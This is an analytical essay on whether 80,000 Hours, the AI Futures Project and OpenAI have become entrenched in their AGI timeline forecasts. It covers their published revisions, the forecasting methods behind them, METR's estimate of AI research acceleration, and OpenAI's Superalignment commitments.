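80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and in 2025 it kept that ranking but devoted more of its work to AI. It gave three reasons. It thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, which most of its staff would not have predicted five years earlier. It also thought that people could influence AI laws and norms because these were still forming, and that it was well placed to help more people do so.

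80,000 Hours cited four sources for its AGI timeline: the Metaculus forecast, Epoch AI's analysis of what might limit the growth of AI, the opinions of insiders at the leading companies, and a review of the arguments written by a researcher who was about to join its staff. It gave no probability of its own. One reader objected that the Metaculus question sets too low a bar for AGI. Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy and said the charity had cited it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved. Bowerman added that strategically important AI, such as AI that automates AI research, might arrive before AGI.

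| Program | What changed | What stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast | About 80% of episodes on AI over the next two years, up from about 12 of 38 in 2024 | Occasional episodes on other subjects |
| Articles | Almost no new articles unrelated to AGI | Old articles, in less prominent positions |
| Job board | A higher bar for jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate | Jobs in those areas that were easy to find and check |
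| One-on-one advising | Little, since advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI | The service itself |
| Headhunting | More staff and more direct outreach to promising candidates | The service itself |
| Career guide | Nothing | A general guide, with a book deal already signed |

The changes were uneven because covering other topics displaced more AI work in some parts of the organization than in others. Adding a global health job to the board takes little away from AI jobs, but a writer who spends a month on factory farming can't spend that month on AI. The charity also defined its subject broadly enough to keep biosecurity and nuclear security, because it thought both had important roles in a world where AGI is close.

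### The objections

Many readers thought 80,000 Hours was giving up broad advice that nobody else could quickly replace. An organizer of a student group at the University of Chicago expected to stop referring new members to the charity. Romain Barbe, who co-founded a French fundraising group, discovered effective altruism through the charity's website and would have skipped a site about AI careers. Barbe's largest donations now go to AI, so a narrower site could lose some of the people the charity most wants to reach.

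The staff accepted much of this. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined, called the loss of newcomers "definitely a hit" but thought the change was worth it. Arden Koehler, who leads the web program, agreed that the audience might shrink but hoped urgency would attract others, such as older people the previous message had not reached. Koehler also thought the existing website did not reflect that timelines might be short, which readers needed to know when choosing a career.

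Jakob Lohmar, another commenter, argued that some organization should give career advice across all causes and that 80,000 Hours was the obvious candidate. A commenter named Jason replied that the same reasoning applies to AI advice, which also needs an experienced organization and may need it sooner. Their disagreement depends on which service another organization could provide more easily. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's community, wanted career advice across all causes to exist but said it was not the right group to provide it for now. Its head hoped that Probably Good, a smaller careers organization, would provide much of it.

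Another reader asked what would happen to the charity's credibility if AI became impressive but leveled off before it was transformative. Koehler answered that the charity's reputation, and therefore its impact, might suffer, but that slow progress would probably be better for the world. The charity planned to tell its users that a career plan relying on fast progress is a bet that might fail. One participant pointed out that a charity would also gain credibility if it warned people early and was right.

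Some people objected to how the charity had made the decision. Ben Plaut, an AI safety researcher, found it odd that one charity's staff had made a choice likely to change the character of the whole effective altruism movement, when most members probably did not share their view of AI. *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a post by a newcomer, accepts that the change may be justified but criticizes the lack of transparency and input. Bowerman told another critic that the charity's purpose was to help solve the most pressing problems, not to bring people into effective altruism. Messinger said the charity had been discussing the change for more than a year. Koehler later responded to the charge that the charity now treated the question of how to do the most good as settled, writing that organizations have always had to choose some intermediate goal to aim at.

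The charity would probably have learned more about the costs to other groups if it had consulted more widely. The announcement barely mentioned those costs, and Bowerman and Koehler both said afterward that they wished it had said more about them. But a poll of the movement would have been weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

### A proposal to commit in advance to reversing

On March 30, a reader who posts as untanglerfish suggested that the charity publicly commit to returning to its old scope if short timelines, the reason for the change, proved false. The suggested triggers were AI investment falling below some number of billions of dollars a year and AI models failing to reach some benchmark by 2030. The reader left both numbers for the charity to fill in. The commitment was meant to reassure people who work on other causes that AI would not take over the movement permanently, but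 nobody had replied to the suggestion two weeks later.

The announcement already contained a looser plan. The charity would have a "reasonably high threshold" for changing its approach. It would identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, such as new information about the likely course of AI or the charity's ability to help, and revisit its priorities after 2025. Five days before the proposal, another reader had asked when the charity would choose these signs, whether it would publish them, and how likely it thought it was that the change was a mistake. These questions had no answer by mid-April either.

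In experiments on failing plans, people persisted less when they had set minimum targets in advance, which gives some support to the reader's approach. A general review has no such target, and the people who chose the strategy decide whether it is working.

The two suggested triggers would probably have worked badly, though. A benchmark that looked demanding in March 2025 could easily have been beaten by 2026, as FrontierMath was, whether or not AGI was close. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, who hosts the charity's podcast, the best models had effectively reached the top of METR's scale for software tasks. Yet AI agents still did badly at running a real café and a real shop. Wiblin would change his mind a lot if agents running such a shop began to compete successfully with human managers, so that would be a better test. Investment is a poor trigger because it can stay high for years when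 investors share the mistaken forecast.

If AGI has not arrived by 2030, that alone would not show that 80,000 Hours should go back to covering global health, because it put AI first in 2016, when forecasts were much longer. The charity would do better to promise to review the decision on set dates, publish its probabilities beforehand, and have someone from outside help judge the result. The first review should come well before 2030, while staff still know how to do the old work.

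### Forecasts lengthen, then shorten

The charity soon had to decide how to respond to evidence against its forecast. In the second half of 2025, expected dates for AGI shifted later, and on January 29, 2026, Wiblin recorded an episode to explain why. Wiblin described the limits on reasoning models and a growing gap between impressive demonstrations and small effects on most workplaces. That gap may exist partly because the models, unlike new employees, don't keep improving during their first months in a job. Wiblin said fully automated AI research would be a shock in 2027 and started to seem plausible only for 2029 or 2030, with a real chance that progress would be much slower.

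Wiblin nonetheless closed the episode by arguing that even long timelines are now short. Well-known skeptics such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun had come to expect that in about ten years AI could replace a human worker, and he thought ten years was an uncomfortably short time to prepare.

According to the same episode, the AI industry can grow quickly until about 2032 by taking chips, electricity and skilled staff from other industries. After that, little will be left to take, so progress should slow unless somebody finds a new source of growth. If AGI has not arrived by then, the chance of its arriving in any given year should probably fall, and that would be a natural time for the charity to reconsider a strategy based on urgency.

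After January, 80,000 Hours also edited the website version of its announcement, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, which now calls AGI plausible "within the next decade". In a footnote, it discloses the edit and adds that staff still consider 2030 plausible but put more probability on 2030 to 2035. It left the forum version unchanged. In May it published a fuller strategy with a still later date.

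| Document | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post, March 2025 | AGI | Plausible by 2030 |
| Website version, edited after January 2026 | AGI | Plausible within the next decade; less than 50% by 2030 and less than 50% for 2030–2035 |
| Strategy, May 2026 | AI that can do the most economically valuable cognitive tasks | Likely by 2040, potentially much sooner |

The change from 2030 to 2040 is smaller than it looks, because "plausible" is a much weaker claim than "likely". Ord's median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, and he gives about a 1 in 5 chance of it arriving within five years. Somebody with roughly that forecast could accept all three statements without changing their mind.

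80,000 Hours (2026) explained in a footnote to the May strategy that it had chosen conservative dates to keep the document from becoming outdated, and asked readers not to take them as its current view. That is reasonable for a page that will stay up for years, but such dates make a poor warning sign, since nobody can show that "likely by 2040" was wrong until 2040. The charity also wrote that its strategy would change if AI were no longer the most pressing problem, but it did not include the warning signs it had planned to identify in 2025.

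By then forecasts had started to shorten again. In July Wiblin called the January episode possibly the worst-timed thing 80,000 Hours had ever published, and moved each stage of the forecast a year earlier. He now considered fully automated AI research imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028. A charity that had broadened its work in January would have had good reason to narrow it again by the summer.

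The high threshold for changing course therefore served 80,000 Hours well, although a charity that ignored the evidence would also have kept its plan. The website edit and Wiblin's two public revisions suggest that staff at 80,000 Hours were paying attention to the evidence.

### Which date the plan needs

80,000 Hours based its 2025 decision on two assumptions, that AI is the most pressing problem and that AGI could arrive within five years, and most of the plan depends on the first. If AGI is plausible within ten years instead, AI can still be the most pressing problem, and people can still influence its laws and norms. Short timelines are also not a direct argument against global health work, where a successful project can save lives within a year or two. The charity cut back that work because it thinks careers in AI do more good.

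Some of the choices do depend on the earlier date. Readers had asked the charity to keep its general website and start a separate one for AI. Koehler had not ruled out a second site, but was leaning toward converting the existing one. One reason was that a new site would need time to build an audience, which is a much weaker objection if there are ten years to build it.

The expected date of AGI also affects whom the charity should try to reach. In its 2026 strategy, the charity noted that older people can often contribute sooner, while younger people are more willing to change careers. A student who begins a five-year doctorate in 2025 will finish too late if AGI arrives in 2029, but could do six years of research after graduating if it arrives in 2036. The charity still aims its website mostly at the younger part of an audience aged roughly 18 to 45, so it has not planned solely around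 AGI arriving by 2030.

This makes the main decision a weak example of entrenchment. The charity kept its plan to concentrate on AI after lengthening its published forecast, but the plan could still be justified under the longer forecast. There is more reason to suspect entrenchment in the choices that relied on urgency, because the charity has not explained publicly whether it reconsidered them when its forecast changed.

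### The case against betting on one date

Ord argues in Forethought's essay that informed people have disagreed about timelines for so long that everyone should hold a broad forecast. His own 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. He thinks people should hedge against early AI by giving it somewhat more weight than its probability alone justifies, but suspects many in AI safety have gone further and are betting on it. He asks career advisers in particular to consider the whole field's mix of work, since their advice affects what many people do.

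If a five-year project such as Ord's book keeps 80% of its value, it has to be only 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as good as one that has its effect immediately. But Ord also accepts that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later. If that doubles the value of immediate work, the slow project has to be 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5 times as good, mostly because of the neglect rather than the delay.

Ord still guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years should stay with it about half the time, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. To show that slow projects can succeed, he cites Giving What We Can, a group he co-founded in 2009 to encourage charitable giving, which more than 10,000 people have joined. But he chose this example in hindsight, from years in which AGI did not arrive. The argument also depends on his forecast. For someone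 who gives transformative AI a 50% chance within five years, the slow project would have to be four times as good.

Ord's calculation treats success as equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Forethought's note on leverage drops that assumption. For work against an AI takeover, it multiplies the reduction in risk by how good the future would be if no takeover happened. Two of its authors estimated the value of that future separately, on a scale where 1 is nearly ideal.

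| AI research fully automated by the end of | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both sets of estimates put the value of preventing a takeover highest in 2035, though they differ by a factor of three to five. An early date increases the risk that a handful of people seize extreme power, while a late one makes it more likely that authoritarian countries control more of the future. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027 on the first set of estimates, and about 54% more on the second. Cutting the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. The authors warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put the 2027 scenario first.

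A careers charity does both fast and slow work. Finding a candidate for a senior safety job can help within months, which suits short timelines. Introducing students to AI risk takes longer to help, but the benefits can compound. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year, and eight more years at those rates would make it two to six times as large. On this reasoning, 80,000 Hours should plan its headhunting around earlier AGI dates than it uses to plan its website.

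### The case for concentrating on short timelines

The strongest reply to Ord is that preparing for a date that is too late does more harm than preparing for one that is too early. Researchers who prepare for AI in 2028 have seven more years to adjust if it arrives in 2035, while those who prepare for 2035 have none if it arrives in 2028. Forethought agrees that work aimed at short timelines builds a research community that can later turn to other problems, but it points out that putting off some slow work, such as developing a strong AI safety field in China, has drawbacks.

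People who care about AI safety may also have unusual influence now. Many of them work at or with the leading AI companies, and Forethought expects their influence to shrink if governments take over the main projects or development moves to China. This is a reason to act soon, even for someone whose median date is 2038.

A single organization also doesn't need the same mix of work as the whole field. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it was "taking a bet", and a charity with one website and a few dozen staff may do better by pursuing one bet well than by hedging within every program. Its users could miss the urgency if the site gave equal space to causes its staff consider much less pressing. This argument holds only if others cover what the charity leaves out, and in 2025 the obvious candidates were either much smaller or unwilling to cover all of it.

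Specializing also makes it harder to change back. In 2025, the commenter calebp predicted that a clearer mission would help the charity hire people who know and care a lot about AI. Koehler (2026), in *80,000 Hours is hiring a lot right now*, reported that the charity had grown to 50 staff by May 2026 and had eight open positions, for which she wanted applicants who care about making advanced AI go well. The charity now lists an "AI-focused internal culture" among its main values. These hires suit the current plan, but few would have joined to give advice on global health, and even fewer would have reason to argue for returning to it.

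## The AI Futures Project: a forecast with a year in its name

Unlike 80,000 Hours, which chose dates vague enough to last for years, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, put the year 2027 in the title of its most famous work. The group moved its forecasts later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, and by November 2026 they were back at 2027. It gave reasons for nearly every change, so outsiders can try to judge whether it returned to 2027 because of the evidence or because it had trouble giving up the date.

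### What the scenario claimed

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain from mid-2025 onward. The company's AI agents are impressive but unreliable at first. Over the course of 2027, it goes from automating all its programming to having superintelligence. The story has two endings, one where development slows down and one where the race continues. The writers said they were trying to predict the future, not recommend one, and they included many figures that people could check later.

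The writers thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives April 2025 medians of 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Eli Lifland, another of the writers. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland explained that they chose what seemed most likely on the big questions, then had to fill in details they considered unlikely. For example, they gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AIs end up with in the story.

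They also wrote the story one period at a time, which can produce an early date even if every choice is sound. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of taking three months and a 20% chance of taking a year. A writer who always picks the more likely duration will write a story that lasts 30 months. But the chance of avoiding every delay is about 11%, and the median time is 48 months.

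### The revisions

The group's forecasts refer to three milestones. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

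| Date | Milestone | Change in median | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | AGI | Lifland: 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to the group's model, and evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down |
| August 2025 | AGI | Kokotajlo: 2028 to the end of 2029 | Ryan Greenblatt's arguments |
| November 2025 | AGI | Kokotajlo: to 2030. Lifland: to 2035 | Progress slower than in the scenario; early results from a new model |
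| January 2026 | AGI | Kokotajlo: to December 2030. Lifland: no real change | New model published |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland: early 2032 to mid-2030 | Faster progress in coding agents |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: to November 2027. Lifland: to January 2030 | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: around the end of 2028 to 2027. The others also moved to 2027 | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic |

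Comparing the November change with the AGI dates in January makes it look larger than it was, because a superhuman AI researcher should arrive before AGI. But the group's AGI forecast also moved much earlier. The group now gives AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, and Kokotajlo's median in January was almost three years later than that.

Some of the August dates may also rest on different assumptions from the earlier ones. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, stated that their forecasts assume AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Their supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, although some of the forecasters were already assuming there would be none. For any forecaster who had allowed for them, part of a move to an earlier date could come from the change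 in assumption.

### How the public came to know a different forecast

Anyone who remembers only one thing about *AI 2027* will probably remember the year. Kokotajlo's own median had been 2027 since December 2022 and was still 2027 when the group started the first draft in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, partly because an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic convinced him. The scenario still came out with 2027 in its title. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the writers added a note to its opening page explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

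In January 2026, newspapers exaggerated the difference between the old and new forecasts. The AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror and others had compared the old most likely year with a figure closer to a median from the new model, and had attributed a forecast based on Lifland's inputs to Kokotajlo. It accepted some of the blame because it had not reported the old medians very prominently and its website had shown Lifland's version by default.

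The mistaken version was still circulating in the fall. On October 12, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that in January Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. His median was actually 2028 before the scenario came out and December 2030 in January, a change of about two and a half years rather than seven. The article also quoted his November 2025 remark that progress was "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, but by October 2026 he had moved his forecast earlier twice and gave even odds of an automated coder within about 13 months.

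The group's own page was also out of date, because its link to the latest forecasts still led to those from January 2026 after the group had published newer ones.

### Grading the scenario

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened. They estimated that the quantitative measures had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. But on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, they had predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain.

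The takeoff in the story starts 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. At 65% of the story's pace, it would start after about 32 months and end after about 51, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so they placed the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, which gives roughly August 2027 to December 2028 without adjusting for that slowdown.

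The single figure depends heavily on judgment. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in February, but the two writers thought that method was worse. They also disclosed that a graph they had shared in 2025 contained an error. METR's time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on the graph. A critic who used the graph and a defender who used the model would disagree about whether the forecast had been too fast, and each could cite a chart from the group.

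### From time horizons to coding speed

Until August 2026 the group's forecasts relied mainly on METR's time horizons. For each model, METR fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. As Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains, this curve gives both the usual time horizon, at 50% success, and a much shorter one at 80%. To forecast an automated coder, the group had to estimate how fast the horizon doubles and how long it must be before AI could replace human programmers.

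In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) changed both estimates. METR had increased its number of very long tasks from 14 to 31, and its new trend was faster. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

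A simple extrapolation shows how much each change matters. Starting from a one-hour horizon, with 2,000 working hours in a year, the old estimates require 12.6 doublings and take 69 months. The new ones require 11 doublings and take 44 months. About 16 of the 25 months saved come from faster doubling, which METR's data supported. The other nine come from the shorter requirement, which was mostly Kokotajlo's impression of one model. (The group's real model is more complicated, and his median moved by about a year and a half.)

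Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) independently supported part of this, finding strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. But faster progress on benchmarks doesn't establish when AGI will arrive. *METR Time Horizons* points out that models might reach the top of the benchmarks without becoming AGI, or the recent doubling time of 3.5 months might not last.

In August the group said that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group added two other methods and gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so the group extrapolates the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, thought the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and guessed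 that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast for an automated coder is May 2028.

The result depends heavily on the current uplift, as this calculation with Kokotajlo's other two estimates shows.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
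| 1.2 | Top of the range METR measured | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | September 2027 |

Neither measurement is reliable. METR (2026) warned that its own figures were probably too low, because more and more programmers refused to join an experiment that required them to do some of the work without AI. The survey figure is probably too high, since employees tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In May METR (2026) had criticized an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its sample size and the way it framed its questions.

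The revenue method combines an estimate of how the leading AI company's revenue rises as its models improve with a guess about how much revenue a company with an automated coder would have. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on things like the share of computing power a company uses to serve customers.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs to every method. They admitted they might have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift calculation's result before settling on its inputs.

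### METR's estimate and the November forecast

On November 5, 2026, METR published the results of eleven weeks inside Anthropic, where its staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including benchmark scores and training compute. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

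Other ways of analyzing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

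Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Press coverage also dropped some of the qualifications. The summary in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic is developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year ago, and that opening does not mention well-specified tasks.

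Five days later the AI Futures Project published its new forecast. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives the same answer, an extra 0.7 or so. By their estimate, this put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. As recently as August, Kokotajlo had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November, and his forecast was the most aggressive in the group.

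They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's "research taste", roughly its skill at choosing which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work is automated | Late 2027 |
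| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the August model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last row comes from running the August model many times and discarding every simulated future in which AI was not speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In the median remaining run, the superhuman AI researcher arrives in February 2027. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later because the runs that matched both figures had slower growth.

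This is a lot of weight to put on runs that were very unlikely under the model. Suppose the 4% was reasonable, and METR was ten times more likely to report such an acceleration if it was real than if it was not. The chance that it was real should then rise only to about 29%. Reaching 80% would require the report to be nearly 100 times as likely. The group instead concluded that its model had been wrong, which would mean the 4% was too low. That may well be right, but the group could not settle on what was wrong with the model, and it kept using the remaining runs.

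METR's range is also wide enough that a true figure of 1.3 would not have surprised METR. With AI accounting for 80% of the extra speed, the AI-driven speed-up would then be only 1.24 times, which would remove much of the reason for the November revision.

Others thought the group had gone too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warned against plans that fail if events take longer. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that METR's evidence concerned only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything, because it may require data that is slow to collect in some fields. METR's report contains nothing that should change their minds about that step. Tadepalli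 also suspected that Anthropic had sped up partly because it had more computing power for experiments, separate from what it uses for training.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AI. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 33 corresponds to a delay of about 20 months. A constant delay of that length would move an arrival from late 2027 to mid-2029, but Naam found that the gap was growing.

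### Is 2027 an entrenched date?

The AI Futures Project's advice depends on the belief that AGI might come soon and that people should prepare for it. The group held that belief in April 2025 and still held it in January 2026, when Lifland's median was 2035. For most of the group's history, therefore, its advice did not depend on the year 2027. The year matters more now, because the group argued in November that AGI arriving in 2027 would make it extremely urgent to pause or slow down.

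The group's revisions are fairly strong evidence against entrenchment. Kokotajlo moved his AGI median later several times between February 2025 and January 2026, although this invited headlines about a failed prophecy. The group graded its own predictions and published the misses. In April 2026 it announced a tentative plan to update its forecasts every quarter. Such a schedule should make revising easier, but the second update slipped to mid-August because the group was busy with another scenario, and METR's report prompted the third.

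The group's changes of method could still suggest that it was attached to its original year. A forecaster who wants a particular answer can keep switching methods until one provides it. Running the old method on the new data is a way to check for this. The group did that in August, when it published results from time horizons alongside those from the two new methods and found little difference. This kind of bias is harder to rule out for the November methods, because the group put together most of the list after seeing METR's report, though it did include the method that gave mid-2028.

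The other is the return to 2027 itself. If attachment to the year was responsible, people without a stake in it should have moved less. Brendan Halstead joined the forecasts in 2026 and is not one of the scenario's named writers. In August his median for an automated coder was January 2029, between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. By November he agreed with them about 2027. But he works with them every day, and that can influence a forecast. Lifland moved his AGI median from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 and later could not remember exactly why, except that it was partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines.

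Outsiders are a better comparison. Many of them also moved to earlier dates in November, and Todd had found in October that most forecasters had underestimated the progress of the previous 18 months. Mowshowitz complained that people were only now making revisions they should have made months before, since the AI companies had already described how fast they were progressing. This supports the direction of the group's change. But Mowshowitz and Tadepalli both stopped short of the group's new forecast, so attachment to the old date may still explain part of the size of the change.

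The title of the November post says the intelligence explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All", but the group predicts in the text that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive that year if nobody deliberately slows development. The group had spent much of January explaining that it was never confident about 2027, and it has now given journalists another headline that overstates its forecast.

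The forecast can be tested soon. If an automated research team is to arrive in 2027, the speed-up from AI should grow well beyond 1.7 times in the first half of that year. The group could say now how large it expects the speed-up to be in March and in June, and how far it would move its median if the figures were lower. In 2025, Kokotajlo moved his date later by more than a year about four months after publishing the scenario. If the speed-up is still near 1.7 times next summer and the forecast has not moved, the case that the forecast is entrenched will be much stronger.

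## OpenAI: dated research goals and long computing contracts

The AI Futures Project can withdraw a forecast by publishing a new one. OpenAI, however, has built its beliefs about AI timelines into a promise to competitors, a four-year research deadline, two dated research goals and about $730 billion of computing contracts. The team with the four-year deadline lasted less than a year, while the contracts have kept growing.

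### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI called the timeline to AGI uncertain and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

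The promise works only if somebody at OpenAI forecasts how soon each competitor will succeed, and the Charter does not give anyone that job. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a competitor was safety-conscious enough to deserve help. A competitor's own forecast is apparently not enough, since OpenAI kept competing with Anthropic after Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI by early 2027.

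A close race might never meet the trigger if "success" means building AGI first. Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of arriving within two years and four companies are equally likely to build it first. Each has a 20% chance of success, so OpenAI would not have to help any of them, even though this is the kind of race it was worried about.

It is unclear how much the Charter's promise to stop competing still counts. The Charter remained on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which sets out the beliefs that guide the company's work, does not mention the promise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote only that there would be periods when the company had to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also promised to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change.

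### A preference for short timelines

In February 2023, Altman explained in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* why the company preferred a slow takeoff. AI that could speed up its own development might cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to adapt. He gave no date for AGI and said it could come soon or far in the future, but he wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff.

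He gave two reasons to want AGI early. Coordination between developers seemed easier if AGI came soon, and there would be less of a "compute overhang", a stock of chips that developers could suddenly put to use once they knew how to build AGI. With fewer chips available, AI could not improve as fast after reaching human level, because someone would first have to make more.

The overhang argument depends on chips being scarce, and OpenAI has since done more than almost anyone to make them plentiful. Critics pointed this out when Altman was trying to raise money for chip manufacturing. A defender could reply that chips create an overhang only while nobody is using them to build the strongest possible AI, which is how OpenAI uses its chips. But a better training method would still spread quickly across a large stock of chips, even if they were already in use. Someone who took the overhang argument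 seriously in 2023 should therefore have become less confident in it as the data centers went up.

This preference also suits a company that wants to build AGI quickly. It may still be right, but OpenAI has a reason not to examine it too closely.

### Four years and a fifth of the computing power

Five months later, OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike wrote that superintelligence seemed far off but could arrive within the decade. The company promised their new team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over those four years. The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a huge scale to work out how to align something much smarter.

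In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike said the team chose a four-year goal because he wanted one that was ambitious but achievable, and early enough to be useful if AI progressed very fast. To meet the goal by mid-2027, the team would need a good idea of which techniques to use by mid-2025 and a mostly finished automated alignment researcher by mid-2026.

Leike also explained in advance how the plan and its deadline depended on AI progress, which few organizations have done as clearly. If models were not yet good enough to do alignment research, the project could take longer without much harm, because superintelligence would be further away too. If superintelligence looked likely to arrive in less than four years, the team would have to adapt. If the models were good enough but the alignment work had failed, OpenAI would have to tell the public that it had missed its goal.

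OpenAI did not give the team long enough to test the plan. In May 2024, days after Sutskever's departure and Leike's resignation, it disbanded the team and reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen sources who said the team had never received anything close to the promised amount. Its computing power came from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports OpenAI's explanation that it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research.

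According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last year. The promise was therefore hard to enforce, since managers could turn down any one request without clearly breaking it.

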